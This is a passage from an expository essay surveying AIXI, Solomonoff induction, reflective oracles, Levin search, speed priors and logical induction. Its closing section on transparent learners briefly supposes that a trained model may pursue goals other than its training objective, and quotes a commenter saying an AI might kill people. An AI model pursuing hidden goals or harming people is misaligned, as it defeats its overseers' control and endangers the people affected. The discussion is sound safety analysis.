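Wyeth's "sink or swim" example shows how the second condition can fail. An agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer. Suppose reaching the island is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent gives itself a 40% chance of swimming once it is in the water, jumping in is worth 0.4, so it stays where it is and never finds out that it would have swum. An agent that planned two steps ahead would realise that it could choose to swim, and would jump. But an agent that does faint in cold water should believe the 40%. An agent that plans further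 ahead assumes it will control its later actions, and the cleaning robot goes back into the radioactive room because it makes the same assumption.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) proved that the problem is not limited to exotic sets of hypotheses, as Catt and colleagues had conjectured. For any fixed number of planning steps, they constructed a universal machine and a computable environment in which the agent never comes to act optimally by its own beliefs, even though the truth is among its hypotheses. The proof uses a specially chosen machine, as with the dogmatic priors described earlier. The agent's behaviour does converge if the agent plans further ahead as time passes.

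### Reflective oracles

An agent's policy is hard to include among the agent's own hypotheses. Adding the policy changes the agent's beliefs, which can change its policy, and the new policy may again be missing. Players who try to predict each other have the same difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of a repeated game learn to predict each other if each gives the others' actual strategies positive probability, which they called a grain of truth. The remaining problem was to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

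In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced the reflective oracle for this purpose. Programs can query it about whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, even if that program also queries the oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. For example, suppose a program queries whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A fixed answer would be wrong, since the program would always output 0 if the oracle always answered yes, and always output 1 if it always answered no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can be consistent in this way for all programs at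 once.

If AIXI's hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle, AIXI becomes a program of the same kind. The hypotheses of this "reflective AIXI" then include worlds that contain it, so the convergence theorem applies again.

Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to address the grain of truth problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) is the full version of that work and corrects its treatment of Kalai and Lehrer's original question. It constructs a set of strategies containing every computable strategy and best responses for every reasonable prior over the set. In a known game repeated forever, Bayesian players with beliefs over this set come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

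In some games an equilibrium requires the players to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so anyone who follows a pattern will lose. Bayesian players have no built-in reason to randomise, but the oracle's random answers lead them to do so. If the players don't know the rules of the game, Wyeth and colleagues prove convergence only for players that use Thompson sampling. These players draw a hypothesis at random according to its probability and act for a while as if it were true. This makes them try things that a purely Bayesian player might avoid forever.

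No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but for at least one such oracle, as for Solomonoff's forecasts, a program can produce estimates that converge to the right answers. This property is called limit-computability, and reflective AIXI has it too. The original AIXI is known to have it only if we accept slightly suboptimal choices. Placing the agent inside its world therefore makes the agent easier to compute in principle, although it still needs unlimited time and memory.

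Many reflective oracles exist, and nothing singles out one as correct. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor. They can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and each arrangement is a consistent set of predictions. A shared oracle can select the same arrangement for both robots, but robots with different oracles may collide. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that sharing an oracle amounts to settling the agents' predictions about each other in advance.

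### Agents that recognise themselves in others

Meulemans and colleagues went further than Self-AIXI by putting the agent and its environment into a single hypothesis, which they call a universe. With a reflective oracle, the resulting agent, embedded AIXI, can be part of its own hypotheses. They also designed another oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which handles only queries about the forecasts of the universal predictor that the agents use. Unlike a reflective oracle, which assigns arbitrary answers to programs that never finish, it leaves their probability unassigned, as Solomonoff did. But all agents must use the same prior and can make only a limited number of queries for each bit of output. Exact planning is then impossible, so the agents approximate plans that grow longer over time.

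An embedded agent can learn about other agents from its own choices. If its program is 1,000 bits long, a universe containing two unrelated agents of that length takes roughly 2,000 bits to describe, while one containing two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,000. The universal prior therefore favours worlds in which other agents resemble this one. Meulemans and colleagues proved that such links between agents exist for any choice of universal machine.

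Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If q is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, the expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and 5 − 4q for defecting. An evidential agent therefore cooperates when q is above 5/7, or about 71%, while a causal agent defects even against an exact copy of itself.

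The same links can make dogmatic priors worse, because an embedded agent may take any departure from its routine as a sign that it lives in a low-reward universe. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs that keep an embedded agent on that policy.

Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* describes a similar agent, self-reflective AIXI, which plans one step at a time and uses a reflective oracle to predict its actions and percepts together. Because it predicts its own misbehaviour, it can learn to avoid radioactive rooms without the hardening patch. Wyeth also found that, with a reflective oracle, joint beliefs differ from Self-AIXI's separate beliefs by at most a constant factor. An agent that starts by treating itself as separate from its environment can approximately learn that it is embedded, and an embedded agent can learn that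 it is effectively separate. The formal boundary between agent and environment therefore matters less to learning than critics supposed. How well the agent acts is less clear. Wyeth tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI is nearly optimal if it trusts itself enough, but later found an error in the proof and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

### Faults of the prior and faults of the planner

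Wyeth's series *AIXI Agent foundations* argues that researchers should state such complaints precisely within the theory of AIXI, and that many of the problems can be fixed there. It helps to sort them by whether a forecaster that never acts would have the same problem. Given observations of robots dropping anvils on their own computers, Solomonoff induction would soon predict that such robots stop moving. The anvil problem therefore comes from AIXI's planner, which assumes it will control its future outputs.

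An agent can plan badly even when all its forecasts are right. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it is certain that it will take the five, it cannot calculate the expected value of taking the ten, because that means dividing by a probability of zero. The universal prior never gives a finite history zero probability, so Wyeth's agent avoids dividing by zero. But Demski and Garrabrant explain why a little uncertainty isn't enough. Suppose an agent goes right at a fork only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, and the damage has other bad effects. It correctly forecasts that going right will be followed by trouble, so it goes left, even if the right-hand path is better for a healthy agent. A more accurate predictor would make the same forecast. The planner needs a way to separate what an action causes from what it is evidence of,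 and functional decision theory does not yet provide a precise one.

When the truth is missing from the hypotheses, the prior is at fault, since a forecaster watching two AIXI agents play each other would also lack a guarantee. Reflective oracles fix this, but the problem matters mainly for ideal agents. Any machine that people can build runs a computable program, so the ordinary universal prior already includes worlds that contain it. However, the machine is much smaller than its world and cannot work through those hypotheses. Oracles don't help with that, and Wyeth no longer believes the theory of AIXI can address limited computation directly. He also sees a risk that a theory of unbounded embedded agents is a "theory of nothing", because any agent inside a computationally limited universe must itself be limited.

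## Universal inference with limited computation

A core engine has to run on a real machine. Solomonoff induction cannot, because it requires the output of every program, including those that never finish. Anyone building an engine on the universal prior must therefore decide which programs to run and for how long.

### Levin search

Leonid Levin, who also added the leaky distributions to the universal prior, published one method, Levin search, in 1973. It works on problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding two factors of 8,633. Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives a program of n bits a share of 2^(−n) of the machine's time. These shares add up to at most 1, for the same reason that the weights in the universal prior do. Because an arbitrary program may print anything, the search checks each answer and stops at the first one that passes,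 such as 89 × 97.

A single processor can do this in rounds. In round i, it runs every program of up to i bits from the beginning and gives each n-bit program 2^(i−n) steps. In round 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and an 8-bit program gets 4, and these limits double each round. If a 5-bit program needs 1,000 steps to solve the problem, it finishes in round 15, when it gets 1,024. By then the search has taken at most about 65,000 steps.

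Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the general bound. If some program p of length ℓ(p) solves the problem, Levin search takes at most

2^(ℓ(p)) × (the time to run p and check its answer)

The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so a long, fast program can give a lower bound than a short, slow one. A 30-bit program that needs 2^40 steps gives a bound of 2^70, while a 50-bit program that needs 2^15 steps gives 2^65.

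The factor 2^(ℓ(p)) is enormous, even though it stays the same however large the problem is and theorists often ignore constant factors. For a 100-bit program that needs a million steps, the total is about 10^36 steps. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need about 40 billion years. A 100-bit program is also short. Even the C program mentioned earlier, which prints 1s forever, takes 224 bits.

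A designer can shorten the search by choosing a programming language in which the solution is short. If the same solution takes 20 bits instead of 100, the search needs about 10^12 steps, which the supercomputer completes in a microsecond instead of 40 billion years. The choice of universal machine therefore matters much more here than it did for an ideal forecaster with unlimited data. Researchers have used Levin search successfully in this way, but most of the credit then belongs to whoever chose the language.

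Levin search also needs a quick way to check each candidate answer, so it doesn't suit problems like forecasting tomorrow's weather, where the answer can't be checked today. Hutter lists reinforcement learning, the kind of problem AIXI addresses, among those that Levin search does not fit. He designed another algorithm that replaces the check with a proof. It starts with a slow but correct program and spends 10% of its time going through proofs to find any that show another program computes the same function within a stated time limit. It spends another 10% computing these time limits for the given problem, and the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far.

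Hutter's algorithm takes at most five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, plus the time needed to find the proof and compute the time limit. If there is a much faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, and it can be proved to work, the algorithm would eventually be almost as fast, even if nobody had discovered the method. But finding a proof of 1,000 bits can take more than 10^300 steps. Hutter calls this added time "tremendous". *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a simpler algorithm, whose slowdown factor grows with the square of the proof's length.

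### AIXI on a budget

Hutter applied a similar idea to whole agents. AIXItl limits computing time per cycle to t and considers every program of up to l bits as a possible policy. In each cycle, a program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

A program could win this contest by overstating its estimate, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof, up to some maximum length, that their estimates are never too high. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* states that AIXItl is guaranteed to do at least as well, by AIXI's own measure of value, as any program within the limits that has such a proof. AIXItl searches for proofs once, at the start. After that, each cycle takes about 2^l × t steps. With a limit of 100 bits and a million steps, AIXItl would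 take about 10^36 steps to choose each action.

The need for proofs also weakens the guarantee. A chess program may win almost every game even though nobody can prove how much reward it will earn. Its programmers could make it eligible by having it always estimate zero reward, which is easy to prove is not an overestimate if rewards are never negative. But AIXItl would then choose almost any other program over it.

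### Charging programs for their time

Levin search gives short programs more time, but it doesn't say how to forecast. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which also lowers the weight of slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a variant with a simple formula:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), over all programs p that print x

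Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. Suppose a 20-bit program takes 2^30 steps to print the data and a 40-bit program takes 2^5. The first has about a million times the weight of the second under the universal prior, but the second has 32 times the weight of the first under the speed prior.

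The formula guarantees good forecasts if some program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. Its weight is then 2^(−100)/n², so the total surprisal of the speed prior is at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits. After a million bits of data this is about 140 bits, compared with at most 100 for the universal prior. For such a source, the forecaster's number of errors grows only with the logarithm of n.

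Unlike M, the speed prior is computable, but the method that Filan and colleagues give takes doubly exponential time, on the order of 2^(2^n) steps for n bits of data. Ignoring constants, that is about 10^308 steps for ten bits. They also used Putnam's diagonal argument to prove that no polynomial-time method exists. If one did, it would fail to predict some sequence that is easy to compute, but the speed prior has to predict such sequences.

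Schmidhuber's original version needs less computation. It predicts well, and in polynomial time, on any sequence that some program prints in polynomial time. But nobody has shown that it predicts sources that involve chance. A much earlier method by Vladimir Vovk always runs in polynomial time, but the user must fix in advance how long a hypothesis may take and how many bits of its program it may read. The method has no guarantee for sources that exceed either limit. A designer can therefore have a fast predictor for a fixed range of sources, or one with an open-ended range that is slower than any source it is guaranteed to learn.

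### Approximating AIXI in the limit

Another possibility is a program that keeps improving its answer and can be stopped at any time. Leike and Hutter (2015) argued in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an ideal agent should at least be approximable by such a program, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. AIXI as Hutter originally defined it does not meet this requirement, for two reasons.

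The first is ties. If two actions are both worth exactly 0.7, the estimates for both approach 0.7, but which estimate is higher may keep changing forever. In that case the program never settles on an action. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem.

The other reason is that the original definition for an agent without a fixed lifetime counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives 0.01, after which the environment continues forever with no reward. An agent using the original definition chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter counted every reward the agent receives, so their agent chooses the first. This change also makes the values easier to approximate, because adding later rewards never lowers the total.

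With both changes, a program can approximate AIXI in the limit, and the margin can shrink towards zero over the agent's lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends this to an agent based on BayesExp, whose extra exploration gives it a guarantee that does not depend on the choice of universal machine.

As with the estimates of Solomonoff's forecasts, nobody can tell whether the program's answer is good yet. Neth's dilemma implies that two such programs built on different universal machines may keep giving different answers however long they run. Wyeth nevertheless prefers this version of AIXI to AIXItl and regards it as arguably the closest thing we have to a core algorithm of intelligence. It is a cleaner theory, but AIXItl finishes each cycle, which a core engine must do to act on time.

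A program can at best approximate AIXI. Suppose a program computed AIXI's choices exactly. An environment could then run the same program and give no reward while the agent acted as predicted, but a reward of 1 at every step after it first deviated. AIXI would learn to expect no reward from acting as predicted. This environment is computable, so it is one of AIXI's hypotheses and keeps a fixed minimum weight. Once the expected reward from acting as predicted fell below that weight, AIXI would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computed its choices.

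### The Monte Carlo agent

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented the first approximation of AIXI that could learn a range of tasks on an ordinary computer. It replaced each half of AIXI with a faster method and no longer considered all programs.

For prediction, they used context-tree weighting. Its hypotheses are trees that forecast the next bit from the most recent ones. One tree might use only the last bit, and another might also use the bit before it, but only if the last bit was 0. Each branch of a tree corresponds to a context, a particular pattern of recent bits, and stores counts of the 0s and 1s that have followed it. If a context has been followed by a 1 three times and a 0 once, the probability that a 1 comes next is (3 + ½)/(4 + 1) = 0.7. The prior gives larger trees less weight, in the spirit of Ockham's razor.

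There are 458,330 such trees that use at most the last five bits, and each additional bit roughly squares that number. Context-tree weighting averages over all of them without listing them. It stores one large tree in which every node combines two options, stopping there or looking one bit further back. Each new bit affects only the nodes on one path, so it requires six updates when the limit is five bits. Most of the experiments used a limit of 96 bits.

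The agent planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which had already worked well in computer Go. It simulated possible futures by choosing actions and drawing the results at random from its learned model, and recorded the total reward of each. After several hundred or several thousand simulations, it took the action with the highest average reward. The search concentrated on promising actions but occasionally returned to those it had tried less often. Given enough simulations, it would have found the same action as a full search to the same depth.

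Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small tasks without telling it the rules. In "Tiger", a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 points and opening the wrong one loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the tiger's correct location 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once loses 6.5 points on average, but after two matching reports it gains about 6.7. In the extended version, the agent must be sitting down to listen and must stand up before opening a door, and the gold is worth 30 points.

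The agent achieved optimal or nearly optimal scores on eight of the tasks:

| Task | Cycles of experience | Search time per action (seconds) | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
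| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker, with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

It matched or outperformed two rival general agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task where they could be compared. Most of its success came from the predictor. Replacing the tree search with a simpler method that built no tree hardly changed the scores on most tasks. The exception was Extended Tiger, where the average fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

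The ninth task was a version of the video game Pacman in which the agent senses only nearby walls, food and ghosts. The game has about 10^60 possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors.

This was a real achievement for a program that started with no knowledge of any of the games, but five million cycles is a lot of practice for a card game with three cards. The agent can also learn far fewer kinds of patterns than AIXI can. For example, a short program can print a sequence with 1s at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0s everywhere else, so Solomonoff induction would soon predict it. But the agent predicts from only the last 96 bits. Once the squares are more than 97 places apart, those bits are all 0s before each 1 and also at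 many other times, so the agent can't tell when the next 1 is due.

The theorem behind its predictions has the same form as Solomonoff's, but uses a small set of trees in place of all computable sources. The bound is useful only if some tree of moderate size describes the environment well. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound. The agent also had to take some random actions to explore, because AIXI's design gives an agent reason to experiment only when it plans far ahead.

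Wyeth sees the influence of AIXI in MuZero, a later DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and many video games by combining tree search with a learned model. David Silver worked on both MuZero and the Monte Carlo agent, though MuZero's model is a neural network rather than an average over trees. *A Model-Free Universal AI* is about agents that estimate the value of actions without building a model of the environment. *From AGI to ASI* says the approximations of AIXI are still impractical, but suggest that scores on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence can rise steadily with more computing power and data.

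### Whether limited reasoning is a different problem

All these methods treat a real reasoner as an ideal one with something removed. Some critics think this is a mistake, because a real reasoner's main difficulty may be one that an ideal reasoner doesn't have.

The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of towns, given a table of the distances between them. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10^16 routes. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that an ideal agent who knows the table compares them all internally and gives the best one at once, but acknowledges that this is no solution from the standpoint of performance. The interesting part of the problem is finding a good route without trying every one, which the ideal agent never has to do.

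Richard Ngo made a more general version of this argument in *Against strong bayesianism*. He used Blockhead, an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could say. Blockhead gives all the right answers but does nothing like thinking. Ngo concluded that an "idealised version" of a process may be a different type of thing from the process. The argument works well against treating Solomonoff induction as a sketch of a core engine, but not against treating it as an optimal standard, because a standard need not resemble thinking any more than the full table of best chess moves does.

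Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality includes computational limits in its standard of rationality, which is the best program a given machine can run. But it does not specify what that program should believe before it has finished computing.

### Logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is doubt about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as whether 1,000,003 is prime. About one number in 14 near a million is prime, so a first estimate might be 7%. The number is odd, which doubles the estimate to about 14%. Its digits add up to 4, so it isn't divisible by 3, and the estimate rises to about 22%. It doesn't end in 5 or 0, so it isn't divisible by 5 either, and the estimate rises to about 27%. Checking that none of the remaining primes below 1,000 divides it would prove that it is prime.

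These estimates are sensible, but they break the laws of probability, under which anything that follows logically from a certainty is itself certain. Someone who is certain of the rules of arithmetic should therefore have given the answer "prime" a probability of 1 from the start. The estimate also rose from 7% to 27% through thought alone, without any new observation of the world. A Solomonoff inductor doesn't need such estimates, because it has already run every program that tests for primes.

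In *Radical Probabilism*, Abram Demski argues that this calls for a more flexible view of rational belief. On the standard Bayesian view, beliefs change only when a person becomes certain of something they observe, and Bayes' rule then fixes all their other probabilities. Demski builds on the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who was uncomfortable with becoming certain of anything. For example, someone who sees a cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is green without becoming certain of any proposition. Radical probabilism still requires beliefs held at any one time to obey the laws of probability, but it doesn't require every change in belief to follow Bayes' rule.

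Some restrictions remain. *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, also by Ngo, states that each probability must eventually settle. If a person's probability for a claim swings between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, someone can repeatedly buy bets from them at the low price and sell them back at the high one, earning 0.4 each time.

### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues turned this idea of betting into a precise standard in *Logical Induction* (2016). The standard uses an imaginary market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share in "1,000,003 is prime" pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Each day the reasoner announces a price for each share, and that price is the probability it gives the statement. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly proves theorems.

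The reasoner must trade at its own prices with many traders. Each trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell in time polynomial in the number of days. A trader exploits the market if, over the outcomes that the theorems proved so far do not rule out, its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without bound. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits the market.

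One example is a series of statements, one per day, each saying that a digit of π further out than the last is a 7. As far as anyone knows, no quick method predicts these digits better than giving each a 10% chance of being a 7. If the reasoner kept pricing shares at 15 cents, a trader could sell it one every day and earn about 5 cents a share on average. To avoid this, the reasoner's prices must approach 10 cents. It therefore comes to assign sensible probabilities to statements about digits it has not had time to calculate.

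*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states that a computable reasoner can meet this criterion whatever process supplies the theorems. The construction lists all the traders, gives each a series of budgets to limit its losses, and combines them into one trading firm. Each day the reasoner sets prices at which the firm can make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, but these prices prevent that.

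Unlike Solomonoff induction, logical induction is therefore computable and deals directly with unfinished thinking. But its guarantee also concerns the long run. A reasoner can assign badly wrong probabilities for a very long time and still meet the criterion, and on any given day its beliefs obey the laws of probability only approximately. The known construction must simulate an ever-growing list of traders, which makes it far too slow for an agent to use for its actual reasoning. Logical induction is better understood as another standard for reasoning, closer to the situation of a real reasoner.

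Wyeth accepts that Solomonoff induction is probably an unrealistic model of bounded reasoning, but thinks it is still valuable as a limit that practical methods approach with more computing power. He regards logical induction as one such approximation, with extra guarantees about consistency and self-trust. He likes the theory but is not convinced that it will last. He also doubts that the particular way an early superintelligence handles its limited computation will affect its behavior much.

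He also objects, on more practical grounds, that logical induction seems to fail his third test of usefulness because it has no known smooth version. He would rather have an agent learn to manipulate symbols in a mental workspace than build logical reasoning into its core.

The point about smoothness is a fair reason to doubt that logical induction will be an engine soon, though it applies equally to Levin search and AIXItl. The appeal to a limit is less convincing because very different reasoners, like the two chess programs discussed earlier, may approach the same ideal. Knowing the ideal therefore helps little in choosing between them.

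### Partial and overlapping models

Logical induction still works with statements that are either true or false. Ngo thinks people mostly reason with larger units, which he calls frames. *Meta-rationality and frames* defines a frame roughly as a cluster of concepts, beliefs, habits, values and other mental processes that tend to be active together. Examples are Darwinism, environmentalism, and the rule of thumb "follow common-sense advice". A finite mind has many frames and lacks the capacity to merge them into one consistent view.

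Suppose an economist and an environmentalist disagree about climate policy. The economist accurately forecasts the effects of many particular taxes and subsidies. The environmentalist makes a few large predictions, such as that current measures will not keep carbon dioxide below 450 parts per million, and considers most of the economist's figures irrelevant. Both may be largely right. Bayes' rule needs hypotheses that exclude one another and assign a probability to every possible observation. The economist's and environmentalist's frames overlap, leave many questions open, and are only roughly true, so it makes little sense to give one a probability of 60% and the other 40%.

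A Bayesian has a good reply about prediction. We can treat frames as predictors instead of candidates for the truth, as Sterkenburg suggested for Solomonoff's hypotheses, and weight them by their success. If a frame has no forecast for some question, we can assign it the average forecast of the others, which leaves its weight unchanged. We can also represent vague claims with exact hypotheses, for example about what a speaker means by "tall".

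Ngo's proposal is similar. He thinks Garrabrant's traders capture much of what frames do, since a trader can specialise in a few questions and gains influence by beating the market. But frames also contain values and recommendations for action, so he would add markets for decisions and some form of voting. Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, suggested that frames are what neuroscientists call hierarchical generative models, in which layers of partial models predict one another's activity. Ngo found this useful but thought it gave too little weight to explicit reasoning, such as a sudden insight someone has while sitting in a dark room.

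Ngo admits that the definition of a frame is very vague, which makes it hard to test whether frames explain thought better than ordinary hypotheses do. The objection is strongest where people have to choose between values. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, compared projects within a worldview by their expected benefits but gave separate budgets to worldviews centred on animal welfare, climate change and AI risk. A record of past forecasts can't show how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a small reduction in the risk of a catastrophe, even if it shows which worldview predicts better.

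## When the hypotheses do the thinking

Solomonoff induction only weighs programs, by their length and by how well they have predicted so far. It has no operation for forming a concept or reasoning with a worldview, so any concepts, models or reasoning must be inside the programs.

Suppose a machine tosses a coin 100 times, replaces it with a new one, and repeats this forever. Each coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best forecaster uses Laplace's rule and restarts the count with each coin. If the first 20 tosses of a coin include 18 heads, the forecast for another head is 19/22, or about 86%, and it returns to 1/2 when the next coin arrives. A short program can do this, so the universal prior includes it as a hypothesis. After enough coins, hypotheses that forecast this way have almost all the weight, and the weights hardly change after that. These hypotheses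 are themselves learning algorithms, and they now do the learning about each new coin. If coin 5,000 favours tails, only the counts inside them change in response.

This division of labour depends partly on how we write the prior. If we write it as a sum over programs on an input tape, some programs read each coin's bias from the tape, and learning consists of reweighting those programs. The forecasts can be identical either way, so we cannot tell from them where the learning happens. Where it happens does not matter if Solomonoff induction is used as an optimal standard, but it does matter if Solomonoff induction is the core of an agent's cognition, because it then has to explain a good part of the agent's thinking.

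### An ideal that searches all methods

The writer nostalgebraist argues in *When does rationality as search have nontrivial implications* that ideals of this kind offer almost nothing a designer can use. The argument starts with the set S of all methods an agent could carry out. A theorist defines an ideal rule R, which searches S and follows the methods that experience suggests work best, or an average weighted by success. R does about as well as the best member of S, but usually isn't in S itself, because no agent could carry out the whole search. For Solomonoff induction, S contains the computable predictors and R is incomputable. For logical induction, S contains traders that run in polynomial time, and R takes longer.

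Any agent that people build is a single member of S. If averaging several models or preferring simple ones is a good idea and a computer can do it, some program in S already does it. The members of S therefore contain all the practical knowledge about prediction, and R adds only the benefit of a search that nobody can perform. In the comments, nostalgebraist compares this to a theory of rationality that advises people to do the most rational thing and also to drink enough water. Drinking water is usually sensible, so sensible people seem to confirm the theory, but following the first half of the advice would already lead them to drink it.

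It is therefore misleading to say that good practical methods approximate the ideal, since they may reach similar results in a different way. Without consulting anyone, a strong chess player may choose much the same moves as someone who consulted every possible player and weighted their advice by past results.

Some commenters replied that people do use searches like R. For example, engineers run programs that try out designs for neural networks, favour those that perform well, and test only a small fraction of the possibilities. nostalgebraist answered that practice usually comes before the ideal, as Ockham's razor came before Solomonoff induction. Much of machine learning can be interpreted as Bayesian averaging over a set of models, but most of the excitement is about new sets of models, and nobody derived neural networks from Bayesian principles.

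Another reply was that chess programs play well by cutting short the search for perfect play. But as with the two chess programs discussed earlier, the ideal doesn't explain why one shortened method works better than another. Similarly, ten terms of the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … estimate π as 3.04, while ten terms of 3 + 4/(2×3×4) − 4/(4×5×6) + … give 3.1418.

A more technical objection is that M belongs to its own search space. Reflective AIXI's hypotheses also include agents like itself. These results were new to nostalgebraist, who accepted that they were relevant but distinguished a theory of rationality meant to guide agents as powerful as the ideal from one meant to guide agents of any power, however small. The theory of reflective AIXI explains why that agent is well designed, but it can't be used to judge whether a real robot is well designed.

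The distinction is sound, but the argument still holds for universal ideals. By nostalgebraist's own account, a more modest ideal has practical implications if its search space is weak enough to leave out something feasible. Context-tree weighting, the predictor in the Monte Carlo agent, meets this condition because it averages over a limited set of trees, and the average is not one of the trees but can be computed quickly. The advice to average over trees instead of picking one in advance is therefore useful. But the trees miss most patterns, and if we enlarge the set to include every program, the average can no longer improve on all the feasible methods. This weakens Wyeth's suggestion that optimal standards show which kinds of thinking are useful, though M can still be a standard for comparison.

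One commenter described a reasoner whose core would do more than a Solomonoff inductor's. It would consider only a few hypotheses at a time and have separate operations for adding and removing them. This reasoner could give the right answer a low probability because it hadn't thought of that answer. That can't happen to a Solomonoff inductor, which starts with every computable hypothesis. Much of the more limited reasoner's intelligence would lie in how it comes up with hypotheses, which the theory of the universal prior does not cover.

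### A readable core with unreadable contents

Some people hope that an AI built from a short, elegant algorithm would be safer than a neural network because its designers could understand it. Wyeth argues in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), which he labels "intuitive speculation", that such an algorithm would start out transparent and become opaque as it learned.

A commenter explained the basic difficulty by asking whether the source code includes the fact that tyres are usually black. If it includes every such fact, it will be enormous and unreadable. If it doesn't, it must define an algorithm that learns them. That algorithm may be simple, but a simple algorithm also produced GPT-3, an early large language model whose workings are hard to interpret.

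Wyeth's best mathematical support is Legg's theorem that any computable predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. For any predictor 1,000 bits long, Putnam's construction gives a sequence that it never learns. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor and perhaps 50 bits of extra instructions, so the predictor cannot learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,050 bits. By the same reasoning, a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must be nearly a million bits long.

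A short program cannot avoid this limit by rewriting itself as it reads the sequence, because its original code already determines every change it will make. The extra complexity has to come from other data. The procedure for training a language model is fairly simple, but the trained network contains information from a huge amount of text. Wyeth points out that this complicated network, not the training procedure, later learns from a user's input.

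Making a program faster can also require making it more complex. By Blum's speedup theorem, some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. A commenter sketched an example in which the task is to run the first N programs on a list, with vastly more steps for the earlier ones. A solver that has stored the results of the first ten can skip the slowest part, and one that has stored the first twenty is faster still. Each faster solver contains a longer table of facts, and some of those facts, such as that a certain program never stops, may have no proof.

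Wyeth also argues that if understanding is a form of compression, deep knowledge should look like random noise, since any visible pattern would allow further compression. This argument is less convincing. A compressed photograph looks like noise until someone opens it with the right software. The shortest program for the odd numbers contains no redundancy, but it is easy to say what it does.

If a human or artificial mind did have a universal core, the core would explain the mind's abilities in roughly the way that natural selection explains eyes. Natural selection explains why animals have eyes, but not how a lens focuses light. Likewise, the core would explain why the mind had learned good predictors, but not how most of its particular skills work, such as recognising a face or choosing a chess move.

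Wyeth concludes that a short algorithm is not necessarily safer, and that what it optimises matters more. A simple training objective doesn't settle what the trained system will optimise either. Language models are trained to predict the next piece of text, but the resulting network may pursue something else. One commenter thought that a well-understood design could at least prevent particular failures. For example, strict limits on an agent's probabilities could protect it from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets money by promising an enormous reward that the agent cannot quite rule out. But the commenter added that understanding a system often just means "you know how the AI will kill you".

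### Christiano's malign prior argument

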